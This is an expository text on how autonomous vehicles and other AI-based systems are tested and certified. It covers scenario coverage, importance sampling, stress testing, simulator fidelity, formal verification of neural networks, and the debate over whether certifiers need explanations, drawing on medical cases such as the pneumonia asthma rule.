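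Coverage figures cannot account for scenarios missing from the engineers' list, because coverage is the percentage of listed scenarios that have been tested. If engineers have tested 950 of the 1,000 scenarios on their list, coverage is 95 per cent whether the list omits ten dangerous situations or ten thousand. Adding 200 newly discovered, untested scenarios would lower coverage to 79 per cent, although the car would be as safe as before and the engineers would know more about it.

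The roundabout fault appeared in a different kind of test, in which the car drives whole laps among simulated vehicles and situations arise without anyone specifying them. These tests find some situations that a list of scenarios omits, but they can't show how the car reacts to something the simulator doesn't contain, such as a horse.

### Making rare failures common

Simulated traffic also makes it possible to estimate a crash rate, but if the traffic is realistic, crashes are as rare as on the road. When a failure has probability p in each run, testers need about 1/p runs to see it once, and many more to measure it. With N runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true value, is about

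√((1 − p) / (pN))

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes about 100 million simulation runs, in which about 100 failures occur.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures more common and then correcting for having done so. Testers replace the natural distribution of situations, P, with a more dangerous one, Q. They multiply each failure by a weight, which is its probability under P divided by its probability under Q. The estimate is the average over all runs, as *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) sets out for the general case:

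estimate = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is everything that happens in run i, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The average approaches the correct value as the number of runs grows, as long as every failure possible under P is also possible under Q.

Suppose an ideal choice of Q makes every failure 100,000 times more common, raising the failure probability from one in a million to one in ten. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00001. Replacing p with one in ten in the error formula gives √(9/N), so the error falls to 10 per cent after 900 runs. Testers would see about 90 failures in those runs, giving an estimate of 90/900 × 0.00001, or one in a million.

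Real weights vary, and a poor Q can produce a badly wrong estimate. Suppose there are two kinds of failure, each with a probability of one in two million, and the testers know of only one. They choose a Q that makes that kind common and leaves the other as rare as before. In nearly every set of 900 runs, the other kind will not appear, and the estimate will be about half the true rate, with no sign that anything is wrong. About once in 2,000 such sets, it will appear with a weight near 1, and the estimate will be roughly a thousand times too high. Statisticians call the method unbiased because these errors cancel out over very many repetitions, but any single set of runs will almost certainly give a wrong estimate.

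In traffic, the weight is the product of factors from every moment of the run. If a driver brakes hard in one out of 10,000 moments of a certain kind, and the simulator makes this happen one time in ten, each hard braking multiplies the weight by 1/1,000, and two reduce it to one in a million. With many vehicles and many moments, the weights soon become very uneven, so the simulator should interfere as little as possible. Liu and colleagues' simulator changes the behaviour of one vehicle at a time, choosing the one most likely to cause a crash. It judges this by how often people make each possible manoeuvre and how likely that manoeuvre is to end in a collision. The testers cannot inspect how the tested car makes decisions, so they use a model of human driving in its place for this calculation.

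### Two accelerated tests

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide when simulated vehicles should do something dangerous. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward, and it works badly here because very few moments in traffic are relevant to crashes. The researchers therefore trained the network only on the critical moments. In one experiment this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, which a network trained on all the data failed to do.

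In a basic test of the method, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. The natural traffic produced 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs, and the trained traffic 3.21 per 1,000. After weighting, the second figure agreed with the first. Reaching a set precision took 190 million runs in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times more common in the trained traffic, and equal weights would have cut the number of runs by roughly that factor. The actual factor was about a tenth of that, presumably because the weights were uneven.

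Three years later, Liu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, used a related method to test Autoware. The software drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with signalled intersections and roundabouts, which took 936 hours of computing. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. Autoware also did not slow down for cars that were clearly about to cut across its right of way. At one green light it stopped for a car facing a red one, blocking the road, because it did not consider traffic lights when predicting what other vehicles would do.

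The newer study is more useful for finding faults than for testing the statistics. If a system crashes every 330 miles, its crash rate can be estimated to within 10 per cent in about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation, which is feasible. A car as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles, and the method has not yet been demonstrated on a complete driving system that safe.

Importance sampling also applies when the randomness comes from the system itself. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often an AI agent would produce a particular rare output. They alter the model's parameters until the output becomes common, and then weight the results. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, and compared the results with independent estimates. Their models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion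 parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Sometimes engineers want to find a realistic failure and fix it, without needing to know how often failures occur. Adaptive stress testing, first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, treats this as a search problem. At each step of a simulation, a search program chooses disturbances, such as a sensor error or a change in a pedestrian's pace, and a model supplies the probability of each. The program gets a high score for reaching a failure and loses points for every unlikely disturbance it used. Over thousands of runs, reinforcement learning or a similar method raises the score, and the result is the most likely route to failure that the search has found.

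The penalty for unlikely events keeps the search from finding only freak conditions. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a related search in which the program learned to fill the scene with dense fog. The fog disabled the car's perception, and the car stopped mid-drive. This weakness is real but not urgent if such fog rarely occurs where the car will operate. With a penalty, a failure that requires fog with a probability of one in 10,000 would rank below a failure that requires three ordinary disturbances, each with a probability of one in ten, because the three together have a probability of one in 1,000.

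The number of failures that a search finds does not show how often the car will fail. The program steers towards failures, so the share of runs that end in one mostly reflects how well it searches. The probability of the most likely route to failure can also be far lower than the total probability of failure. Suppose that route has a probability of one in a million, and a thousand other routes each have a probability of one in ten million. Those thousand routes add up to one in 10,000, a hundred times the probability of the route the search returned. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, because the program may have looked in the wrong places or stopped too soon.

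### Whether the simulator resembles the road

Feng and colleagues showed that their accelerated traffic gives the same crash rate as their natural traffic, but both were simulations. They take the natural traffic to represent the real world because they built it from recorded driving. Better sampling cannot show whether it represents the real world well enough.

One way to check a simulator is to fill it with simulated human drivers and compare their crashes with police records. Liu and colleagues got 2.93 crashes per million miles in simulation, against 3.00 in five years of Michigan data. The mix of crash types was also close to the real one. Simulated drivers crash because each has some probability of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while, and the team adjusted the probabilities of such errors until the mix of crashes resembled the real one, which makes the match weaker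 evidence that the simulator is realistic. They had no real data with which to compare the simulated speeds, traffic density and waiting times. Even a perfect match would show only that simulated people crash into each other realistically, and people may drive differently around a driverless car.

Another check is to run the same test in both places. Bloomfield and colleagues did this with a self-driving golf cart, which they tested in a fully virtual environment and on rollers in a small laboratory. Several problems appeared only in the laboratory:

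- the cart seldom recognised a vehicle ahead of it
- after a single command to brake, it could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely
- its laser scanner missed some obstacles in the camera's blind spot, which it was there to cover

The laboratory test had faults too. The "vehicle" was a picture of the back of a car printed on a panel with a lot of white around it, and the vision software often classified the whole panel as a bed. Bloomfield and colleagues suspect that the software was trained on pictures of cars in more natural surroundings, so the cart might have done better on a road. A mismatch between two test settings shows that at least one is unrealistic, but engineers still have to work out which.

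The engineers could not repeat a test exactly in the virtual environment, because the computer could process only about 57 seconds of driving per minute and its timing changed from one run to the next. This matters most after a software update, because if a result changes, they cannot tell whether the new code or the simulator's timing is responsible.

The problem also arises in space robotics. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm for catching space debris. Its developers had written 20 formal requirements, and the physical hardware could not meet some that the arm had seemed to meet in simulation.

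Many newer simulators use a model trained on recorded driving to generate the movements of other road users, and sometimes the camera images too. These simulators can look much more natural than ones with hand-written rules, but they learn mostly from uneventful driving because recordings contain few crashes. Liu and colleagues note that a simulator can reproduce ordinary driving well and still get the rate of dangerous events wrong. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tries to address this problem by retrieving records of real crashes that resemble the current scene and using them to guide the simulated drivers.

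Small errors also accumulate, because a learned simulator generates each moment from the one before. If each tenth of a second had a 99.9 per cent chance of staying realistic, a 30-second encounter would stay realistic throughout only 74 per cent of the time. Searching for failures makes the problem worse, because a program that looks for crashes will find them wherever they are easiest to cause, including where the simulator is wrong, as when a pedestrian vanishes behind a van and reappears in front of the car.

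Engineers cannot practically check a simulated death rate against real deaths, because they would need the hundreds of millions of miles of driving that the simulation was supposed to avoid. They instead compare more frequent events, such as hard braking and near misses, and have to assume that a simulator that predicts these accurately will also predict deaths accurately.

### What a solver can prove about a neural network

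Tests and simulations only ever sample the possible inputs. Formal verification covers all the inputs in a stated range at once, by mathematical proof. For networks that classify images, the property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. They take a picture x₀ that the network classifies correctly and choose a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if it gives the same classification to every picture x that satisfies

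|xⱼ − x₀ⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

A program called a solver can try to prove that every picture within set limits gets the same classification. It looks for a counterexample, which is a picture within those limits that gets a different classification. If the solver finds one, the property is false. If it shows that none exists, the property is proved for every picture in the range. The solver may also run out of time before it can show whether the property holds.

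Solvers avoid checking pictures one by one by calculating the range of values that each part of the network can produce. Many networks consist largely of units that let positive numbers through and replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose a tiny network has two such units, one receiving x and the other −x, and adds their outputs. The solver has to prove that the sum never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The solver then considers two cases. When x is zero or positive, the second unit outputs zero and the sum is x; when x is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the sum is −x. The sum is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof. With n units that could go either way, there may be up to 2ⁿ cases, so larger networks quickly become harder to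 verify. Modern solvers spend most of their effort on calculating tighter ranges so that they need fewer splits.

An early success of formal proof came in 2017, when researchers at Stanford University proved properties of experimental neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take in five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and choose between advice such as turning left or carrying on. One proof showed that, under certain conditions, they never advise carrying on when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Because the inputs are physical quantities, a range of inputs corresponds to a range of real encounters, and an engineer can write down what the advice should be for all of them.

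The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each and are still a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's more recent progress. Eleven teams entered, up from eight in 2025. The organisers set 3,618 problems on 553 networks. Each problem consisted of a network, a property to verify and a time limit.

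| Network | Parameters | Input values | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Safe advice throughout a range of encounters |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Same sign after small pixel changes |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same object after changes of 1/255 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same object after changes to between one and all of the pixel values |

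The table gives the size of the problems that the organisers set. A network's inclusion does not mean that a solver proved anything about it. Difficulty depends not only on size but also on the kinds of calculation a network uses, which make the transformer, the design behind most current AI systems, hard to verify. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers and classify small photographs with about 60 per cent accuracy.

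A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. In the competition, a correct result earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, and one set of problems is designed to catch solvers that report false proofs. Many solvers calculate with exact numbers, but the network runs on a computer that rounds them, so their results can differ when a value is very close to the limit. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, was largely the work of an AI coding assistant that its makers used over two months. Anyone relying on its proofs for safety would want an independent check, though this may be a good way to build a solver.

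### Why robustness does not mean recognising pedestrians

A solver might prove that a pedestrian detector is locally robust at a particular photograph, with a limit of 1/255. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this lets each colour value change by at most one step. For a small picture with 3,072 values, the number of pictures the proof covers has 1,466 digits, even counting only whole steps, and all of them would look the same to a person.

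If the pedestrian in the photograph moves sideways by a single pixel, the new picture is usually outside the range the proof covers. Where a dark coat with a value of 40 meets a pale wall with a value of 200, the pixels along the edge change by 160 steps. The proof also doesn't cover a picture of a different pedestrian, or of the same street in the rain. Raising the limit on pixel changes to 160 steps would not help, because the range would then include pictures with no visible person, which a good detector should not label as pedestrians.

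A detector can also be robust and still fail completely. One that outputs "pedestrian" for every picture is perfectly robust at every photograph of a pedestrian, but it would keep a car from ever moving. In a less extreme case, one of the traffic sign networks in the competition classified 96 per cent of German signs correctly but only 82 per cent of Chinese signs of the same types. Proving that the network is robust at a German photograph would not reveal this drop.

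Engineers would like to prove that the detector finds every pedestrian in every picture the camera could take. They cannot state this formally because they lack a specification of what counts as a pedestrian. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that robustness at individual points is not evidence that the whole system is robust. They think some vision software may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety, but that the prospects are better for software that plans the car's movements, because engineers can state more of what it should do.

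Some researchers prove properties of generated pictures. In one set of problems described by Ladner and colleagues, a network draws the view from a car, given the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The solver combines the two into a single network with five inputs and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance throughout a small range of those inputs. Such a proof covers changes that matter on a road, such as a vehicle being slightly nearer. But it holds only for pictures that the first network can draw, so engineers again have to show that a simulator, in this case the first network, matches reality.

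## Why certifiers ask for the reasons behind a decision

Mileage, scenario tests and proofs show what a system does under particular conditions, and some certifiers also want to know why. Britain's nuclear safety principles, for example, require whoever runs a site to "demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards" there. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report advising the Office for Nuclear Regulation, considers what "understanding" could mean when a neural network makes some of the decisions. It distinguishes knowing why a system took an action from knowing it well enough to predict what it will do with a given input, and concludes that neither is feasible for most commercial AI products.

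A certificate concerns future behaviour, so a certifier mainly needs to predict. The usual case for explanations is that knowing why a system acts helps with prediction where tests fall short. It has four premises:

1. Tests sample only part of the conditions in which the system will operate.
2. A system can pass its tests for reasons that do not hold elsewhere.
3. A faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what actually determined the output, can reveal such reasons.
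4. No other practical evidence would reveal them as well.

The first three premises establish only that explanations are useful for certification. The conclusion that certification needs them depends on the fourth premise.

Few people dispute the first premise. ONR adds that even thorough testing can miss a defect between two test cases, because a small change in input can greatly change a learned component's output.

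### Right answers for reasons that fail elsewhere

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, a network gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors.

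The researchers also tried a method that produces readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This was true because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to bring their risk below that of the others. But a doctor who followed the rule and sent these patients home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

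Ordinary testing could not have exposed this. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthmatics die with intensive care and 25 per cent would die without it. A model trained on hospital records predicts 5 per cent. A test on other patients from the same records confirms the figure, as does a test at another hospital where doctors also send asthmatics to intensive care. The error appears only when a hospital acts on the predictions.

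The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment, and a network might have learned from this that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

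In the second well-known case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well neural networks work at hospitals that did not supply their training images (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a network had relied on features specific to each hospital's images rather than on signs of disease.

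Such features can be informative. Suppose half the pictures come from hospital A, where 30 per cent of patients have pneumonia, and half from hospital B, where 2 per cent do. A network that recognises only the hospital, and rates every picture from A as riskier, would rank a patient with pneumonia above one without it 76 per cent of the time, counting each tie as half a correct ranking. Within either hospital, it would do no better than chance.

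In a more recent example, from the 2026 tests, Autoware stopped needlessly at a green light because it left traffic lights out of its predictions about other vehicles. With no other car nearby, the software drives on correctly. Here a simulation exposed the fault, and engineers who know the reason for it can expect the same trouble at other junctions without testing each one.

### What an explanation can add to a test

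Suppose a detector recognises people on a crossing only when there are painted stripes under them, and one crossing in 1,000 has lost its stripes. Testers who pick crossings at random need about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one without stripes. A faithful explanation of a successful detection could show the reliance on stripes at the first crossing they test.

The advantage is large here because the system relies on the bad reason in ordinary cases but fails only in rare ones. If the fault instead arose only when a detector encountered a particular pattern of snow, explanations of its decisions in dry weather would not reveal it. Explaining individual decisions is also a form of sampling, so it has some of the same limits as testing.

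*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares two neural networks that predict whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. One was right 86.5 per cent of the time and the other 87.1 per cent, so the test scores gave little reason to prefer either. A method that scores how much each input contributes to the output showed that the first network relied very little on age, gender or ethnicity and more on facts that doctors consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The second, slightly more accurate network relied more on age and gender.

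A regulator can learn from this what to ask about, but not which network is safer. McDermid and colleagues warn that a model can be biased even if it ignores such characteristics. They don't report testing the two networks at another hospital, so the example doesn't show whether the network with the more familiar reasons would have worked better there.

Someone also has to recognise a bad reason. Doctors spotted the asthma rule because they knew asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A later model of the same patients also predicted a lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but say this needs investigation. An explanation alone isn't enough to determine whether an unexpected reason is a mistake or a discovery.

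### Repairing, supervising and contesting

Engineers, operators and the people affected by a decision each have their own use for the reasons behind it. These uses give three more arguments for asking for reasons, none of which depends on the claim that tests miss faults.

Engineers need to know why a system failed in order to repair it. If a car misses a pedestrian, they can add training pictures, but a detector that misses people in dark coats needs different pictures from one that misses people beside parked vans. Under Britain's nuclear principles, an organisation is expected to understand why outcomes differ from what it intended. The Office for Nuclear Regulation suggests that an organisation might partly do this by identifying the type of cause, such as too little training data or a software fault, without fully explaining the decision.

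Repair is easiest with an interpretable model, one simple or structured enough for a person to follow its computation directly. Caruana and colleagues built such a model from the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It calculates a risk score as

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each xⱼ is a fact about the patient, such as age, and each fⱼ is a curve showing how that fact raises or lowers the score. The second sum covers pairs of facts that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. The model has 56 terms, one for each of its 46 facts and 10 pairs, and a doctor can inspect a graph of each.

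This model learned the asthma pattern too. An expert can delete the asthma term to remove its effect on the score, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The expert needs medical knowledge to decide by how much, because hospitals seldom left asthmatics without intensive care and the records therefore contain little evidence of their risk without it.

Operators need reasons to judge when to step in. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a design for a robot that patrols a nuclear waste store and measures radiation. If the robot skips one stop and drives to another, and the operator asks why, it reports that its sensors show an obstacle on the way to the skipped stop and displays the picture. An operator who sees only a shadow in the picture can send the robot back.

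This works because the robot is slow and the operator has time to look. A car at 30 mph covers 13 metres every second, and McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers could use explanations while driving. The operator also needs the right knowledge. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), a study of machine learning in clinical care, points out that the case for explanations assumes doctors have enough technical expertise to question a model. Experiments are needed to establish whether explanations improve an operator's decisions.

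People may need reasons to contest a decision about them, whatever rights the law gives them. An applicant who learns that a bank refused her a mortgage because of a missed payment can show that the payment arrived. Her complaint would stand even if the bank were right about 999 other applicants, and its overall error rate would not help her make it. Justice in how an institution decides is a separate aim from accuracy, and *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) appeals to this kind of justice to argue for explainable AI in allocating scarce medical resources.

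In a review of the medical debate, Blackman and Veerapen report the opposing view that patients are entitled to good reasons and a chance to challenge a decision, but that institutions can often provide both without explaining how a tool works. A hospital committee can give its own reasons even if one piece of its evidence came from an opaque model. But this requires a person to make the final decision, and a pedestrian has no chance to question a driverless car before it moves.

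### The whole model or one decision

An explanation can cover how the whole model behaves in general, such as "asthma lowers the risk score", or what led to a particular output, such as "this patient got a low score mainly because of her age". McDermid and colleagues set out which kind of explanation different people need.

| Who needs the account | When | Whole model | One decision |
|---|---|---|---|
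| Regulator approving a system | Before use | Yes | No |
| Company putting it into service | Before use | Yes | No |
| Accident investigator | After the event | Yes | Yes |
| Expert user, such as a doctor | At the time of the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary user | At the time of the decision | No | Yes |
| Person affected by the decision | At the time of the decision | No | Yes |

To assess a system for conditions in which it has not been tested, a certifier mainly needs an explanation of the whole model, because the certifier has to approve decisions that the system has not yet made. Supervision and complaints usually concern a single decision, while repair can require either kind of explanation. A regulator may also want an explanation of the training data, for example to check that they cover every type of road junction in the country, and the engineers then have to explain their own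 choices.

Certifiers most need explanations of the whole model, which are harder to get. McDermid and colleagues note that methods for explaining complex models cover single decisions far more often than the whole model. Collecting many explanations of single decisions can reveal a common pattern, but it will miss anything that happens only in conditions nobody included.

The distinction is less strict than the table suggests. In the design by Luckcuck and colleagues, before the robot enters service, an inspector can ask it why it can't go to a particular spot. The software tries out the instruction internally and answers that the spot is too close to a waste drum. The answer explains one decision, but it also lets the inspector check that the robot applies a safety rule for the right reason.

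The robot can answer such questions reliably because it uses explicit logic to choose between plans that people wrote. It uses learning only for narrower tasks, such as recognising objects. It could explain that it stopped because its camera software reported an obstacle, but not why the software mistook a shadow for one.

### Medicine without mechanisms

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. The most influential opponent of requiring explainability in their review is the ethicist Alex John London, who set out his case in 2019.

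London argues that doctors know little about the causes of many diseases and often prescribe effective treatments whose mechanisms are uncertain. Others in the debate cite paracetamol, some antidepressants and gastric bypass surgery as examples. Many convincing medical theories have also turned out to be wrong, so London considers rigorous testing a better guide than an account of how something is supposed to work. He adds that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can lead to avoidable deaths.

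This challenges the fourth premise. If good trials can establish that a drug is safe without explaining how it works, they should be able to do the same for a model. London also argues that the model in the asthma case correctly predicted deaths under standard care, and that the mistake was to expect it to predict deaths without that care. Given records of each patient's treatment, even a simple model would learn that asthmatics are at high risk outside intensive care.

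Caruana (2022) accepts part of this in slides for a talk, calling the same model good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under their usual care. The asthma rule was therefore a failure of validation, because the model met its specification but the specification did not fit the task of choosing treatment. London's remedy, however, requires records of asthmatics who did not go to intensive care, and these were scarce because asthmatics normally went there. The researchers also had to realise that treatment mattered, which they did because they could read the rule.

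Another objection to the comparison with drugs, discussed in Blackman and Veerapen's review, is that drug trial results usually carry over to other hospitals, while machine learning results may not. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made the quality of many pictures too low for it to grade. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors could foresee such problems by comparing their patients and equipment with the training data, without an explanation of any output. This seems right for known differences such as lighting.

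The rarity of failures matters more for autonomous vehicles and aircraft. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, the trial can show with 95 per cent confidence that it affects fewer than one in 1,000. London's argument is strongest where testing can provide such confidence. Testing cannot provide it for road deaths or airliner crashes before the system enters service. A driverless car's software also changes with each update, whereas a drug's formula stays the same.

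Blackman and Veerapen mainly defend opaque models that a doctor uses alongside other evidence, and they find the case against autonomous opaque models compelling. Their defence therefore does not apply to a car that drives itself.

### Doubts about current explanations

Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors decide about individual patients. A typical method colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the output. If it highlights part of a lung, a doctor may assume the model responded to a shadow from pneumonia. The same colours would appear if it had responded to a tube or a scanning mark in that area. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend relying mainly on validation, at the original hospital and elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations.

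They challenge the third premise as it applies to post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after an opaque model has produced its output. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, similarly describes such explanations as unstable and often a poor match for the model's actual logic, so they can add uncertainty where people expect them to remove it. Experiments are needed to establish how faithful the explanations are, and the results may differ between methods.

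The objection is much weaker against the pneumonia model with 56 terms, because its graphs are the model itself, not the output of a second method that could misdescribe it. Engineers can also still use imperfect explanations to look for faults. If an explanation highlights the corner of an X-ray, far from the lungs, an engineer has good reason to run another test. She wastes an afternoon if the explanation is wrong, but a doctor who trusts a wrong explanation may give the wrong treatment.

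The philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned in 2020 whether people who ask for interpretability want it for its own sake. They usually want something else, such as a model that makes few errors or does not discriminate, and there may be more direct ways to get it. If a certifier worries that an X-ray model relies on cues specific to one hospital, engineers can test it at new hospitals, as Zech and colleagues did. If the worry is discrimination, they can compare error rates between groups. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey, also describes explanations as unnecessary for such aims and their benefits as still unproven in practice.

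This is a strong objection to the fourth premise when the certifier can name the danger, but she has to think of it first. Nobody would have compared asthmatics treated at home with those in intensive care unless they already suspected that treatment was distorting the predictions. A list of dangers, like a list of driving scenarios, can leave out the one that matters. The best argument for explanations is that they sometimes reveal a danger nobody had listed, which a certifier can then confirm with a direct test.

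### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. She agrees that these decisions require understanding, but not that post hoc explanations provide it. Such an explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. People then have to trust both the model and the explanation, and either can be wrong.

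Rudin denies that opaque models are necessarily more accurate than interpretable ones. Part of their apparent advantage, according to the summary in Blackman and Veerapen's review, may come from fitting the test data too closely. In Caruana and colleagues' study, the interpretable model ranked patients correctly 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 84.9 per cent for the best opaque method they tested and 84.3 per cent for logistic regression. On a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it matched the best opaque method. The neural networks of the 1990s may still have been slightly more accurate than the interpretable model, as they had beaten logistic regression on the pneumonia patients by about two points.

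Blackman and Veerapen object that interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model can at most equal the best overall. This is correct, but engineers choose among models they have trained on limited data, and the best possible model may not be among them. Whether interpretable models do better in practice depends on the task.

Medical records suit interpretable models because each input already means something to a doctor. A camera picture consists of thousands of colour values, and an inspector would learn nothing from a graph of how one pixel affects the output. McDermid and colleagues weigh understanding against performance. They accept that if understanding a model is essential, the choice may be limited to interpretable ones. For driverless cars, they think a more powerful model could be justifiable if engineers can still explain its decisions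 when they investigate an incident.

Developers can also divide the system, as Luckcuck and colleagues do with their robot. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes another case, DAISY, an experimental system for assessing patients in British emergency departments. DAISY applies rules written by clinicians to vital signs, symptoms and other information, and leaves the final judgement to a clinician. A driverless car could similarly use readable rules to decide when to brake and a neural network to recognise what is ahead. Rudin's proposal would then cover the braking decision but not the recognition it depends on.

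Even a readable model has to be checked carefully. In the pneumonia model, the graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The records contained no heart rates in this range because hospital staff had entered all normal values as zero. To discover this, someone had to notice the odd shape and go back to the data. This is feasible with 56 graphs, but a model with 50,000 readable terms would be almost as hard to check as an opaque one.

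### Inspecting a model like a structure

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, want certifiers to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", while keeping performance tests as part of the evidence. They compare explaining a model to inspecting a bridge, where an inspector looks for cracks even if the bridge has carried every load so far.

They propose three kinds of check. Engineers would compare explanations with known physics, such as the conservation of energy. They would also watch how explanations change in extreme or unfamiliar conditions, which might reveal a weakness before the error rate rises. Finally, they would treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model's output is uncertain. If the model gives the same answer for two nearly identical airflows but the explanations differ greatly, that answer deserves less confidence.

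Vinuesa and colleagues concede that a perfect model would not need these checks, but they consider such a model unrealistic. They also accept that an explanation can create a false sense of understanding, and that engineers must test whether it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. Their proposal answers Ghassemi's objection only if the explanations pass those tests. They did not test whether certifiers who use the checks catch more of the dangerous models.

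The first check is also easier in some fields than in others. An engineer can reject a model of airflow that violates the conservation of energy. No comparable law defines what makes a shape a pedestrian, so an inspector would have to rely on common sense about which features should matter.

McDermid and colleagues argue more modestly that explanations may come to play a larger part in assurance, because they think assurance for machine learning is unlikely to become as rigorous as it is for conventional software. Since autonomy transfers decisions from people to machines, showing how the machine decides is one way to gain confidence in the transfer. They also insist that explanation methods cannot justify a decision, and that the people who chose the data and the model must still do so. Assurance for machine learning is less rigorous, but that does not mean explanations are good enough to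 make up the difference.

### When an explanation is necessary

Certification doesn't always need explanations. Testing alone can support a modest target, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. If the tests represent real use and the system doesn't change, a certifier could reasonably approve it without knowing the reasons for its decisions. ONR's review found that opaque systems are compatible with the nuclear rules on what a licensee must understand about work it buys in.

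The weaker claim, that explanations are useful, has good support. The asthma rule led researchers to reject the models that had scored best in their tests. There is better evidence that explanations help find faults during development than that they help someone judge a single decision as it happens.

A middle position is that explanations are necessary for some uses. This is most convincing when acting on a model's outputs changes the conditions that made them accurate, as in the asthma case, because further tests on old records will repeat the error. A controlled trial might expose the error, but only by putting patients at risk. Explanations are also necessary when a person has a right to contest the grounds of a decision, because she is asking for those grounds.

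Testing before release cannot rule out very rare failures, so a certifier needs other evidence, though not necessarily an explanation. A separate monitor that stops the car, or a narrower operational design domain, might reduce the risk without anyone knowing why the detector makes mistakes. If such measures are not enough and no faithful explanation is available, the certifier should refuse approval. Accepting an unreliable explanation because the rules require one would leave the danger unchanged and make it harder to see.

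## How explanations are made and how their accuracy is tested

Explanation methods answer different questions, so an explanation can be accurate and still not address what a certifier wanted to know.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley attribution | A model, one input, and values that stand for "absent" | A score for each feature of the input | How much did each feature contribute to this output? |
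| Saliency map | A neural network and one picture | The same picture with influential areas coloured | Which parts of the picture affected this output? |
| Counterfactual | A model, one input and a different output | A changed input that produces that output | What would have had to be different? |
| Causal model | Data on many cases, plus assumptions about causes | A diagram of causes and effects, with the size of each effect | What would happen if someone changed this? |
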